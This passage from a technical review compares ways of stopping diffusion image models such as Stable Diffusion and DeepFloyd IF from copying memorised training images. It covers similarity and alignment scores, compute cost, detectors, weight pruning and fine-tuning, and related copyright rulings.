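Joo and colleagues tested several settings of each method on 500 prompts for version 1.4 and 219 for version 2.0, with ten images per prompt. The table shows one setting per method, chosen here to keep SSCD scores fairly similar where possible. Where a row lists two settings, the first is for version 1.4 and the second for version 2.0.

| Method and setting | SSCD, 1.4 | CLIP | ImageReward | SSCD, 2.0 | CLIP | ImageReward |
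|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 0.544 | 0.301 | −0.01 | 0.295 | 0.264 | −0.43 |
| Six random tokens | 0.273 | 0.241 | −0.55 | 0.232 | 0.236 | −0.80 |
| Embedding optimisation, target 5 / 60 | 0.253 | 0.264 | −0.33 | 0.215 | 0.226 | −0.97 |
| Uniform rescaling, C = 1.3 / 1.35 | 0.266 | 0.263 | −0.25 | 0.234 | 0.237 | −0.84 |
| Reversed guidance, strength 1 | 0.240 | 0.241 | −0.66 | 0.157 | 0.173 | −1.49 |
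| Adjusted noise per image, target 1.1 / 10 | 0.277 | 0.274 | −0.26 | 0.225 | 0.248 | −0.77 |
| Smoothing and reweighting, σ = 1 | 0.233 | 0.277 | −0.19 | 0.209 | 0.258 | −0.55 |

On version 1.4, Joo and colleagues' smoothing and reweighting method kept the most alignment. Adjusted noise came next, and embedding optimisation and uniform rescaling were nearly equal. Random tokens did much worse, lowering the CLIP score by 0.060, compared with 0.038 for rescaling, for about the same reduction in similarity.

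On version 2.0, random tokens, embedding optimisation and uniform rescaling lie on almost the same curve, so the advantage of choosing what to change over changing it at random largely disappears in this test. The targets for embedding optimisation also differ between models, from 3 to 6 on version 1.4 and from 40 to 70 on version 2.0, so an operator can't reuse one model's setting on the other.

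All four smoothing widths that Joo and colleagues tried are on the Pareto frontier for both versions, but a setting on the frontier can still be a poor choice. On version 2.0, widening the smoothing from $\sigma = 1$ to $\sigma = 4$ lowered the SSCD score from 0.209 to 0.165, but it also lowered the CLIP score from 0.258 to 0.221 and ImageReward from −0.55 to −1.08. Reversed guidance was the most extreme case. At its strongest setting on version 2.0, it had an SSCD score of 0.105 but a CLIP score of only 0.111, which suggests that the pictures had little to do with the prompts.

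### Verbatim and template copies

In *You Don't Need All That Attention*, Zhao and colleagues kept only prompts that score above 0.7 without mitigation. This left 72 verbatim and 143 template prompts for version 1.4, and 96 template prompts for version 2.0. For each method, they chose the setting with the lowest SSCD score, allowing the CLIP score to fall about 15% below a reference value.

| Method | Verbatim, 1.4 | Template, 1.4 | Template, 2.0 |
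|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 0.875 | 0.776 | 0.735 |
| Random tokens | 0.328 | 0.617 | 0.543 |
| Embedding optimisation | 0.115 | 0.545 | 0.260 |
| Uniform rescaling | 0.113 | 0.602 | 0.356 |
| Adjusted starting noise | 0.191 | 0.479 | 0.401 |
| GUARD, attenuation only | 0.109 | 0.530 | 0.193 |
| GUARD, full method | 0.079 | 0.517 | 0.193 |

GUARD, which weakens tokens with unusually high attention, had the lowest score in two of the three groups. In the third group, template copies on version 1.4, adjusted starting noise did better than GUARD, but it did worse than both embedding optimisation and uniform rescaling in the other two. Every method left an average score near or above 0.5 in the third group, so many of these pictures would still count as copies.

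Allowing a 15% drop in CLIP score is generous, since inserting four random tokens lowered the score by 13% in Joo and colleagues' test. When Zhao and colleagues instead chose the setting with the best CLIP score, the methods differed little on template copies for version 1.4, with SSCD scores from 0.655 to 0.699. The differences remained large for verbatim copies, with scores from 0.206 for GUARD to 0.526 for random tokens.

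Zhao and colleagues also ran the methods on all 500 prompts. The selected settings had almost the same CLIP scores, from 0.218 to 0.223, so the SSCD scores can be compared directly:

| Method | SSCD, 1.4 | SSCD, 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 0.524 | 0.333 |
| Random tokens | 0.366 | 0.274 |
| Uniform rescaling | 0.350 | 0.200 |
| Embedding optimisation | 0.255 | 0.152 |
| Adjusted starting noise | 0.239 | 0.176 |
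| GUARD, full method | 0.201 | 0.137 |

Embedding optimisation clearly beat uniform rescaling here. The two performed almost equally in Joo and colleagues' test on version 1.4, and rescaling did much better in Kim and No's test.

### Where the rankings change

Lian and colleagues tested each method at four settings and ranked their own, which weakens selected attention heads, first on both versions. On version 1.4, at SSCD scores between 0.16 and 0.19, its CLIP score was 0.259, compared with 0.253 for embedding optimisation, 0.247 for uniform rescaling, 0.246 for adjusted noise, 0.239 for random tokens and 0.232 for reversed guidance.

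The order was different on version 2.0. At SSCD scores between 0.24 and 0.29, the CLIP score was 0.273 for Lian and colleagues' method, 0.263 for random tokens, 0.253 for uniform rescaling, 0.251 for embedding optimisation, 0.230 for adjusted noise and 0.211 for reversed guidance. Random tokens did better than embedding optimisation in this test, almost the same in Joo and colleagues' test, and much worse in Zhao and colleagues'. Adjusted noise ranked second on version 2.0 in Joo and colleagues' test but second to last in Lian and colleagues'.

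Before mitigation, Lian and colleagues measured an SSCD score of 0.631 for model version 2.0 on 219 prompts, while Joo and colleagues measured 0.295 on nominally the same prompts. A score of 0.266 after mitigation would be a 58% reduction from the first score but only 10% from the second. The papers list different versions of the SSCD network, but their scores for model version 1.4 are close (0.512 and 0.544), so the network is unlikely to be the main reason for the gap. Different reference images for the 219 prompts could explain it, but neither paper gives enough detail to check.

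The choice of prompts also affects which kind of copying looks harder to prevent. Zhao and colleagues found template copies harder to prevent with every method. With Lian and colleagues' default setting on version 1.4, the template group ended with a lower SSCD score than the verbatim group (0.146 against 0.198). But their template group started at 0.432, compared with 0.776 for Zhao and colleagues' group, so it must contain many prompts that led to little copying even before mitigation.

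On version 1.4, random tokens had a worse trade-off than embedding optimisation in all three papers that tested several settings of both, and reversed guidance did poorly in both papers that included it. The newer attention methods, which either choose particular tokens or heads, or spread attention before strengthening it, consistently beat uniform rescaling.

The papers introducing GUARD, the new padding, smoothing with reweighting, and head projection do not compare these newer methods with one another, so it is still unclear which is best. A rough comparison is possible on version 1.4, where Lian and colleagues and Joo and colleagues start from similar scores. Head projection reduced the SSCD score by 69% and smoothing with $\sigma = 10$ by 66%, both with a CLIP score of 0.259. Because the test set-ups differ, this gap is too small to show which method is better.

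### Running time and memory

Three of the papers report running time on version 1.4, each on a different graphics processor: an A5000 for Zhao and colleagues, an L40S for Kim and No, and an A100 for Lian and colleagues. The table gives seconds per image, which for Lian and colleagues is their total for 500 samples divided by 500. The memory figures are from Zhao and colleagues.

| Method | A5000 | A100 | L40S | Memory |
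|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 7.6 s | – | – | 6.2 GiB |
| Random tokens | 7.6 s | 5.5 s | 3.3 s | 6.2 GiB |
| Embedding optimisation | 9.2 s | 3.0 s | 3.6 s | 12.7 GiB |
| Uniform rescaling | 15.3 s | 2.2 s | 3.4 s | 6.2 GiB |
| Adjusted starting noise | 12.1 s | 4.8 s | – | 14.4 GiB |
| Reversed guidance | – | 10.8 s | – | – |
| GUARD, attenuation only | 7.8 s | – | – | 6.1 GiB |
| GUARD, full method | 11.0 s | – | – | 6.5 GiB |
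| Head projection | – | 2.2 s | – | – |
| "!" as padding, end token masked | – | – | 3.2 s | – |

Uniform rescaling was the slowest method on the A5000 and the fastest on the A100. Random tokens, which need no extra runs of the U-Net, took almost twice as long as embedding optimisation on the A100. These differences must come largely from the implementations.

The number of U-Net runs is a steadier measure of the added computation. Ordinary generation with 50 steps runs the U-Net 100 times, 50 with the prompt and 50 without. GUARD runs it 150 times, which is 50% more, and Zhao and colleagues measured a 45% increase in time. Embedding optimisation adds up to ten gradient steps. A backward pass takes roughly twice as much computation as a forward pass, so each gradient step is equivalent to about three U-Net runs, and ten steps add about 30%. The measured increase was 22%. Random insertion,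 new padding and changes to attention add almost no computation if the code is efficient.

The methods differ more clearly in how much memory they use. Ordinary generation needs about 6 GB. Embedding optimisation and adjusted starting noise, which both calculate gradients, need more than twice as much, so neither would fit on a 12 GB graphics card in the form that Zhao and colleagues ran.

### Treating only flagged prompts

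An operator can limit the loss of quality by applying a method only to prompts that a detector flags. Joo and colleagues tested this on version 1.4, with Wen and colleagues' first-step measure as the detector and smoothing with $\sigma = 4$ as the method. They set the detector's threshold using 500 ordinary prompts.

| Ordinary prompts flagged | Memorised prompts flagged | Mean SSCD score, memorised |
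|---|---|---|
| No treatment | – | 0.5486 |
| 0% | 32.2% | 0.4078 |
| 1% | 51.8% | 0.3622 |
| 5% | 57.8% | 0.3475 |
| 20% | 80.8% | 0.2783 |
| All prompts treated | – | 0.2078 |

At a false-positive rate of 5%, selective treatment achieved about 60% of the reduction from treating every prompt. The detector missed 211 of the 500 memorised prompts, and treatment would have helped these almost as much as the flagged ones. Judging from the averages, treatment lowered the score of a flagged prompt by 0.35 and would have lowered that of a missed prompt by 0.33.

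For the 500 ordinary prompts, ImageReward fell by only 0.0065 on average, and by 0.129 for the 25 that the detector flagged. If one prompt in a hundred is memorised, in line with the rough estimate for Stable Diffusion 2.1, then out of 10,000 prompts the detector would flag 58 of the 100 memorised ones and 495 ordinary ones. Treating every prompt would cover the other 42 memorised ones but would also alter 9,405 more ordinary ones.

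Whether it is worth using a detector to treat only flagged prompts depends on how the treatment affects ordinary images. The new padding and head projection barely changed the CLIP score on ordinary prompts, so with these methods a detector preserves little quality and lets many copies through. A detector makes more sense for embedding optimisation, partly because that method takes extra time and memory.

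The detector's performance is uncertain. At a false-positive rate of 1% on version 1.4, the same measure detected 89.6% of memorised prompts in results reported by Asthana and Belagiannis, 51.8% in Joo and colleagues' test and 34.3% in Lian and colleagues'. The first and last tests used ordinary prompts from similar sources, so the reason for the gap between them is unclear. An operator would need to measure the detection rate on its own users' prompts.

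### Weaknesses of the measures

A method can have a low average SSCD score and still produce many copies. Joo and colleagues tested a weaker version of their method that mixes the changed attention with the original. Over 340 prompts, the mean score was 0.363, well below the usual threshold of 0.5. Yet 50.2% of the four-image batches contained at least one image above 0.5, so at least one image in eight was above it. For someone whose photograph is in the training data, the share of images above the threshold matters more than the mean.

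Yarkoni and colleagues found that SSCD can also miss template copies that people can see. A method that changes the colours and details of a template might therefore lower the SSCD score more than it reduces recognisable copying.

The CLIP score has a different problem, which is that the network used to calculate it is related to the text encoder of the model being tested. Joo and colleagues and Lian and colleagues both use a version of CLIP trained on LAION. It is a different network from the encoder inside Stable Diffusion 1.4, but it was trained in the same way and may have similar weaknesses. If both networks tend to give too little weight to a word such as "without", an image that doesn't reflect the word can still get a good score.

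The scoring network was trained on LAION, probably including many of the memorised images with their captions, so it may also score a copy higher than an equally suitable new picture. In Zhao and colleagues' test, verbatim copies generated without mitigation had a CLIP score of 0.346, compared with 0.299 for images that version 1.4 generated from a sample of its training captions. Some loss of CLIP score may therefore be unavoidable when a method removes an exact copy, even if the new picture follows the prompt well.

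Other quality measures can rank the methods differently. In Joo and colleagues' results for version 1.4, uniform rescaling with $C = 1.15$ had a lower CLIP score than adjusted noise with a target of 1.3 (0.273 against 0.281) but a better ImageReward (−0.12 against −0.18). Lian and colleagues found that random tokens and reversed guidance gave the best FID and the most varied images, but those images matched the prompts poorly.

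All of these comparisons rely on automatic scores. ImageReward comes closest to human judgement because it was trained on people's rankings of pictures, but those rankings reflect preference, not copying. A better test would be to show people the training image, the prompt and the new picture, and ask them separately whether the new picture copies the training image and whether it matches the prompt.

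Each paper's method tends to do best in that paper's own comparison, and tuning may be part of the reason. Joo and colleagues guarded against this in one experiment by choosing settings on 160 prompts and testing them on 340 others. Zhao and colleagues searched over three settings for GUARD, separately for verbatim and template copies, and reported the best run for each measure. Uniform rescaling has only one main setting to tune, so it had fewer chances to do well. An operator also couldn't tune this way for each user, because they wouldn't know in advance which kind of copy a new prompt will produce.

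## What stays in the model, and how far the results carry over

An SSCD score measures a model's output, not what the model contains. Inserting random words, optimising the text embedding and rescaling attention change how a prompt affects generation but leave the trained weights unchanged. If a method stops "Ann Graham Lotz" from producing the stored photograph, running the same weights without the method produces it again.

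Anyone can download Stable Diffusion's weights and easily run them without the mitigation, which is only part of the code that runs the model. In *Finding DoRI*, Kowalczuk and colleagues therefore consider such methods suitable only for models that a company runs on its own servers. Zhao and colleagues accept the same limit for GUARD, since someone with access to the weights can still recover memorised training images.

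Models built on the original weights tend to copy most of the same images, and they don't inherit the mitigation. Majhi and Bagchi certified 36 MemBench images as copied by version 1.4 and 35 as copied by version 1.5, which continues version 1.4's training. The two lists share 32 images. They also certified 30 for RealisticVision 5.1, which was fine-tuned from version 1.5, and 29 of those were among the original 36.

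### Many inputs for one image

Kowalczuk and colleagues tested two methods that do change the model's weights, by pruning those most active for a memorised prompt. NeMo removes the neurons that *Finding NeMo* located in cross-attention, and Wanda removes individual weights in other layers. The researchers then checked whether text embeddings that did not come from a typed prompt could still make the model generate the memorised image.

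The table shows their results for verbatim copies on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Each score is the median across images of the highest SSCD score among ten outputs per image. An image counts as reproduced if at least one of its outputs scores above 0.7.

| Model | Input | SSCD score | Images reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Memorised prompt | 0.90 | 98% |
| Pruned with NeMo | Memorised prompt | 0.33 | 20% |
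| Pruned with NeMo | Other embedding | 0.91 | 99% |
| Pruned with Wanda | Memorised prompt | 0.20 | 0% |
| Pruned with Wanda | Other embedding | 0.76 | 72% |
| Original, images not memorised | Their own prompt | 0.17 | 0% |
| Original, images not memorised | Other embedding | 0.48 | 0% |

The last row is a control. An embedding for version 1.4 has 77 × 768 = 59,136 numbers, more than the 16,384 in the latent of a standard 512-pixel image, so it could in principle describe a picture in detail instead of retrieving one from the model. The rise from 0.17 to 0.48 suggests that the embedding supplies some of the likeness. But no image outside the memorised set passed 0.7, while most memorised images did even after pruning, so the pruned models evidently still contained information about those images.

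These embeddings need not be close to the original prompt's. Kowalczuk and colleagues found 100 embeddings, scattered widely across the embedding space, that all reproduced the same image. Removing 10% of the weights with Wanda, instead of 1%, eliminated the copies but also made the model's other images much worse. They conclude that current methods can't reliably locate a memorised image in the weights, though they don't rule out that some form of localisation exists.

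Their main experiments covered pruning and unlearning, not the three families of methods described here, but one conclusion applies to all three. If an image remains in the model after some weights are removed, it also remains when no weights change. It is less clear whether an unusual input could defeat one of these methods while the method is active. Pruning makes a fixed change based on one prompt, whereas embedding optimisation, GUARD and head projection recalculate their changes for every input, so a new input that leads to the image does not automatically evade them. However, each of them responds to a particular signal, such as a large text-conditional noise prediction or a spike in attention, that researchers identified using known memorised prompts. Other inputs for the same image may not produce that signal.

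Users of a hosted service can normally enter only words, and there may be no wording that produces one of these embeddings. But different wordings can lead to the same image. The 61 images in Majhi and Bagchi's audit have 1,826 prompts between them, about 30 each. A test that uses one caption per image can't show whether a method works for the other wordings.

### Removing the image by fine-tuning

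Kowalczuk and colleagues argue that removing a memorised image requires changes throughout the model. They ran memorised prompts through a pruned model to make substitute images with similar content and style but different details. They then fine-tuned all the weights so that inputs that had produced the copy would produce the substitutes instead. They also included ordinary captioned images from LAION in the training, which helped preserve the model's general abilities.

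After five passes through the data, other embeddings could reproduce only 2% of the images. The figure was 39% for SISS, an existing method for unlearning individual images, and 97% to 98% for two methods designed to remove whole concepts. FID on ordinary captions improved slightly, from 14.44 to 13.61. Fine-tuning with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights, did not remove the images.

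This approach needs a list of images to remove, so an image that nobody has identified stays in the model. A method that acts on every prompt may suppress that image even if nobody knows it is there. Like retraining, this approach can't repair models that people have already downloaded. Zhao and colleagues add that unlearning requires another round of training for each new set of images, and they cite evidence from other models that information thought to have been removed often resurfaces. The results in the table are for verbatim copies. Kowalczuk and colleagues also saw template copies return after pruning, but SSCD did not measure these properly because their details vary.

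### Stored copies and outputs in copyright law

The difference between suppressing and removing an image may matter legally, because a copy inside a model and a copy in its output raise separate questions. Cooper and Grimmelmann, in *The Files are in the Computer* (2025), use "memorisation" when the model itself contains a near-exact copy of a substantial part of a work, and "regurgitation" when it outputs one. The methods described here prevent regurgitation. Outputs can create liability by themselves. In November 2026, an adviser to the EU's highest court suggested that Google could be liable for Gemini responses that infringe copyright (Law360, *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*).

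In November 2025, two courts reached opposite conclusions on whether a model contains copies of copyrighted works. In GEMA v OpenAI, the Munich Regional Court found that ChatGPT contained copies of song lyrics, which also appeared in its outputs. In Getty Images v Stability AI, the High Court in London found that Stable Diffusion was not itself an infringing copy of Getty's images. Neither ruling is necessarily final, because the Munich court is a court of first instance and Getty's challenge reached the Court of Appeal in November 2026, as described in Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

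In *Probabilistic “Copies” in Generative AI Models*, Lemley and Cooper (2026) expect US courts to find that a language model contains a copy of a work only if the work is easy to extract, though both authors consider this unsatisfactory as policy. Courts had not yet decided the question when the article appeared. Lemley had no clients at the time, but he has represented Stability AI in another copyright case. If courts applied the same test to image models, suppression could help a company that keeps its weights private. It would probably help less with a model that anyone can download and run without the safeguard.

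### Copies that a test can miss on version 2.0

Nearly all the mitigation results come from Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0, and a test that works on one version can fail on the other. Majhi and Bagchi matched captions to recover 164 source images for the 219 memorised prompts of version 2.0. They could not certify any of these images as copied when they compared each one only with the outputs of its own prompt. However, 1,184 of the 1,576 outputs (75%) copied some image in the set. When they compared each output with all the candidates, their audit selected 189 of 197 prompts.

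Many training images share the templates that version 2.0 copies, but mitigation tests usually compare an output only with the training image paired with its prompt. Low SSCD scores on version 2.0 are therefore weaker evidence of success than similar scores for verbatim copies on version 1.4.

### A test on DeepFloyd IF

Joo and colleagues, in *Rethinking Memorization Mitigation in Diffusion Models*, also tried their smoothing and reweighting of attention on DeepFloyd IF, which generates pixels rather than latents and encodes prompts with T5, a language model trained only on text. They changed the attention in the model's first stage, using settings chosen on Stable Diffusion. Image locations in this model attend to both text and image positions, and they altered only the weights on text. Because T5 has no beginning token to exempt, they applied the smoothing to the whole text.

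| | Template copies | SSCD score | CLIP score | ImageReward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 56 of 144 | 0.199 | 0.3045 | 0.40 |
| Smoothing and reweighting | 29 of 144 | 0.153 | 0.2842 | 0.11 |

On DeepFloyd IF, the method roughly halved the number of template copies, but one output in five was still a copy. ImageReward fell by 0.29, close to the 0.32 drop on version 1.4 with $\sigma = 4$. The average SSCD score fell by only 23%, compared with 62% on version 1.4. Settings chosen for DeepFloyd IF might give a better balance between reducing copies and preserving ImageReward.

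The 144 generated images also have limited variety, because they come from 48 prompts, each run with three random seeds, and the prompts share 11 groups of reference images. Each group accounts for about 13 generated images on average, so success on two or three groups could explain the entire drop of 27 copies. Joo and colleagues did not run other mitigation methods on this model, so the test shows that their method can transfer but not how it compares with the others.

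### What changes with a T5 encoder

T5's encoder, unlike CLIP's, attends in both directions, so every position can contain information from the whole prompt. A random word inserted near the end can therefore change the vectors of all the earlier words. Masking the positions after the prompt also does not remove every summary of the prompt, because the word positions can carry the same information.

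Two of the simplest methods rely on features of CLIP that T5 lacks. Uniform attention rescaling moves attention to the beginning token, which T5 doesn't have. The new padding proposed by Kim and No works on version 1.4 by removing near-copies of CLIP's end token, but T5 pads with a different token and was never trained to summarise a caption in its end token.

Imagen, a Google model with two billion parameters that also uses T5, copies training images too. *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* generated 500 images for each of the 1,000 most duplicated prompts and identified 23 training images as memorised, a higher rate than for Stable Diffusion.

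### Text and image in the same attention layer

Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1 replace the U-Net with a transformer. Black Forest Labs released FLUX.1 in August 2024, according to *Demystifying Flux Architecture* (2025). Neither model has separate cross-attention layers. Text and image positions share one attention operation, so an image location receives

$$\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q_{\text{img}}\,[K_{\text{txt}};\,K_{\text{img}}]^T}{\sqrt{d}}\right)[V_{\text{txt}};\,V_{\text{img}}],$$

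where the square brackets join the text and image positions into one list. The weights over the whole list sum to 1, so a change to the text weights also changes how much the location draws on the rest of the picture.

In the earlier six-token example, the softmax terms added up to 94.9, and masking the two summary tokens raised the trigger word's share from 21.2% to 25.1%. Suppose that image positions add another 300 to the total. The trigger word then starts with 5.1%, and masking the summary tokens raises this only to 5.3%, because the image positions take most of the freed weight. This makes masking safer but boosting the beginning token riskier. Raising that token's score from 4 to 5 lowers the image positions' combined share from 76% to 61%, which could make the parts of the picture fit together less well.

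Stable Diffusion 3 still has a beginning token because it combines embeddings from CLIP and T5, whereas FLUX.1 passes only T5's sequence to its attention layers. In both models, the text vectors also change from layer to layer as they attend to the image and to one another, so information from a trigger token can spread after the encoder has finished. Both models also feed a single CLIP summary of the prompt into their layers by a separate route, so changing the attention weights does not block it.

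Embedding optimisation needs less adaptation. These models mix the finished latent and the noise as $x_t = (1-t)\,x_0 + t\,\epsilon$, with $t$ running from 1 to 0, and predict $v = \epsilon - x_0$ instead of the noise alone. The estimate of the finished latent is then $\hat{x}_0 = x_t - t\,v$, and the gap between the estimates with and without the prompt is

$$\hat{x}_p - \hat{x}_\emptyset = -t\,(v_p - v_\emptyset).$$

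At the first step $t = 1$, so the difference between the two predictions is the same size as the gap between the two estimates. Wen and colleagues' measure can therefore still show how strongly the prompt affects the first step, but it requires a prediction without the prompt. Stable Diffusion 3 normally makes one, whereas the downloadable "dev" version of FLUX.1 takes the guidance strength as an input and makes a single prediction per step. A detector or optimiser that compares the two predictions would need extra computation on FLUX.1 dev, and its results might differ because the developers trained that model to imitate guidance.

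### Results on Stable Diffusion 3

Two papers from 2026 tested mitigation on Stable Diffusion 3. Both started from Webster's 500 prompts and kept those that scored above 0.3 without mitigation, which left 39 for Zhao and colleagues and 32 for Lian and colleagues (*Memorization Lives in a Few Attention Heads*). Lian and colleagues separated the part of the joint attention in which image locations attend to text so that they could use their head projection. Zhao and colleagues left out uniform rescaling because it does not apply to this architecture. Each cell gives the SSCD score followed by the CLIP score.

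| Method | Zhao and colleagues | Lian and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| No mitigation | 0.337 / 0.213 | 0.337 / 0.263 |
| Random tokens | 0.286 / 0.182 | 0.225 / 0.237 |
| Embedding optimisation | 0.303 / 0.182 | 0.229 / 0.244 |
| Adjusted starting noise | 0.200 / 0.182 | 0.244 / 0.245 |
| Reversed guidance | – | 0.229 / 0.222 |
| GUARD, attenuation only | 0.204 / 0.185 | – |
| GUARD, full method | 0.168 / 0.181 | – |
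| Head projection | – | 0.222 / 0.253 |

Even without mitigation, the average score is well below 0.5, so a typical output in these tests would not count as a copy. The results mainly show how far each method reduces a moderate resemblance. Some of the reduction may also come from how the researchers chose the prompts, because a prompt's score can exceed 0.3 partly by chance, and any change to generation tends to remove that chance resemblance.

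The rankings are uncertain too. Adjusted noise did much better than random tokens in Zhao and colleagues' test but slightly worse in Lian and colleagues'. It lost about 15% of its CLIP score in the first test and about 7% in the second. In Zhao and colleagues' results, the margins of error for embedding optimisation and no mitigation overlap. The full GUARD method shows a clearer reduction. Head projection has almost the same SSCD score as random tokens, so its main advantage is its higher CLIP score.

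Stable Diffusion 3 may copy often even though few prompts were usable, because Webster found the prompts by searching for copies in an older model. A newer model trained on different data may have memorised other images. Yarkoni and colleagues obtained template copies from version 3.5, which shows that newer models can still copy.

### SDXL and FLUX

SDXL, a larger successor to Stable Diffusion 2 that keeps the U-Net but uses two text encoders, also lacks an established set of memorised prompts. *Steering Away from Memorization* (2026), which proposes a reinforcement learning method, creates its own set by fine-tuning SDXL with LoRA on 51 of Webster's image–prompt pairs. Every prompt then has a known training image, but the model learned these images through a small set of added weights. Images it memorised during its original training may respond differently to mitigation.

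There appear to be no published measurements of how well any of the three families works on FLUX.1. Black Forest Labs has not disclosed the training data, so researchers can't search it for matches as they did with LAION. They could look for matching pictures on the web, as Hong and colleagues did for MemBench, but a match would not prove that the picture was in the training data.
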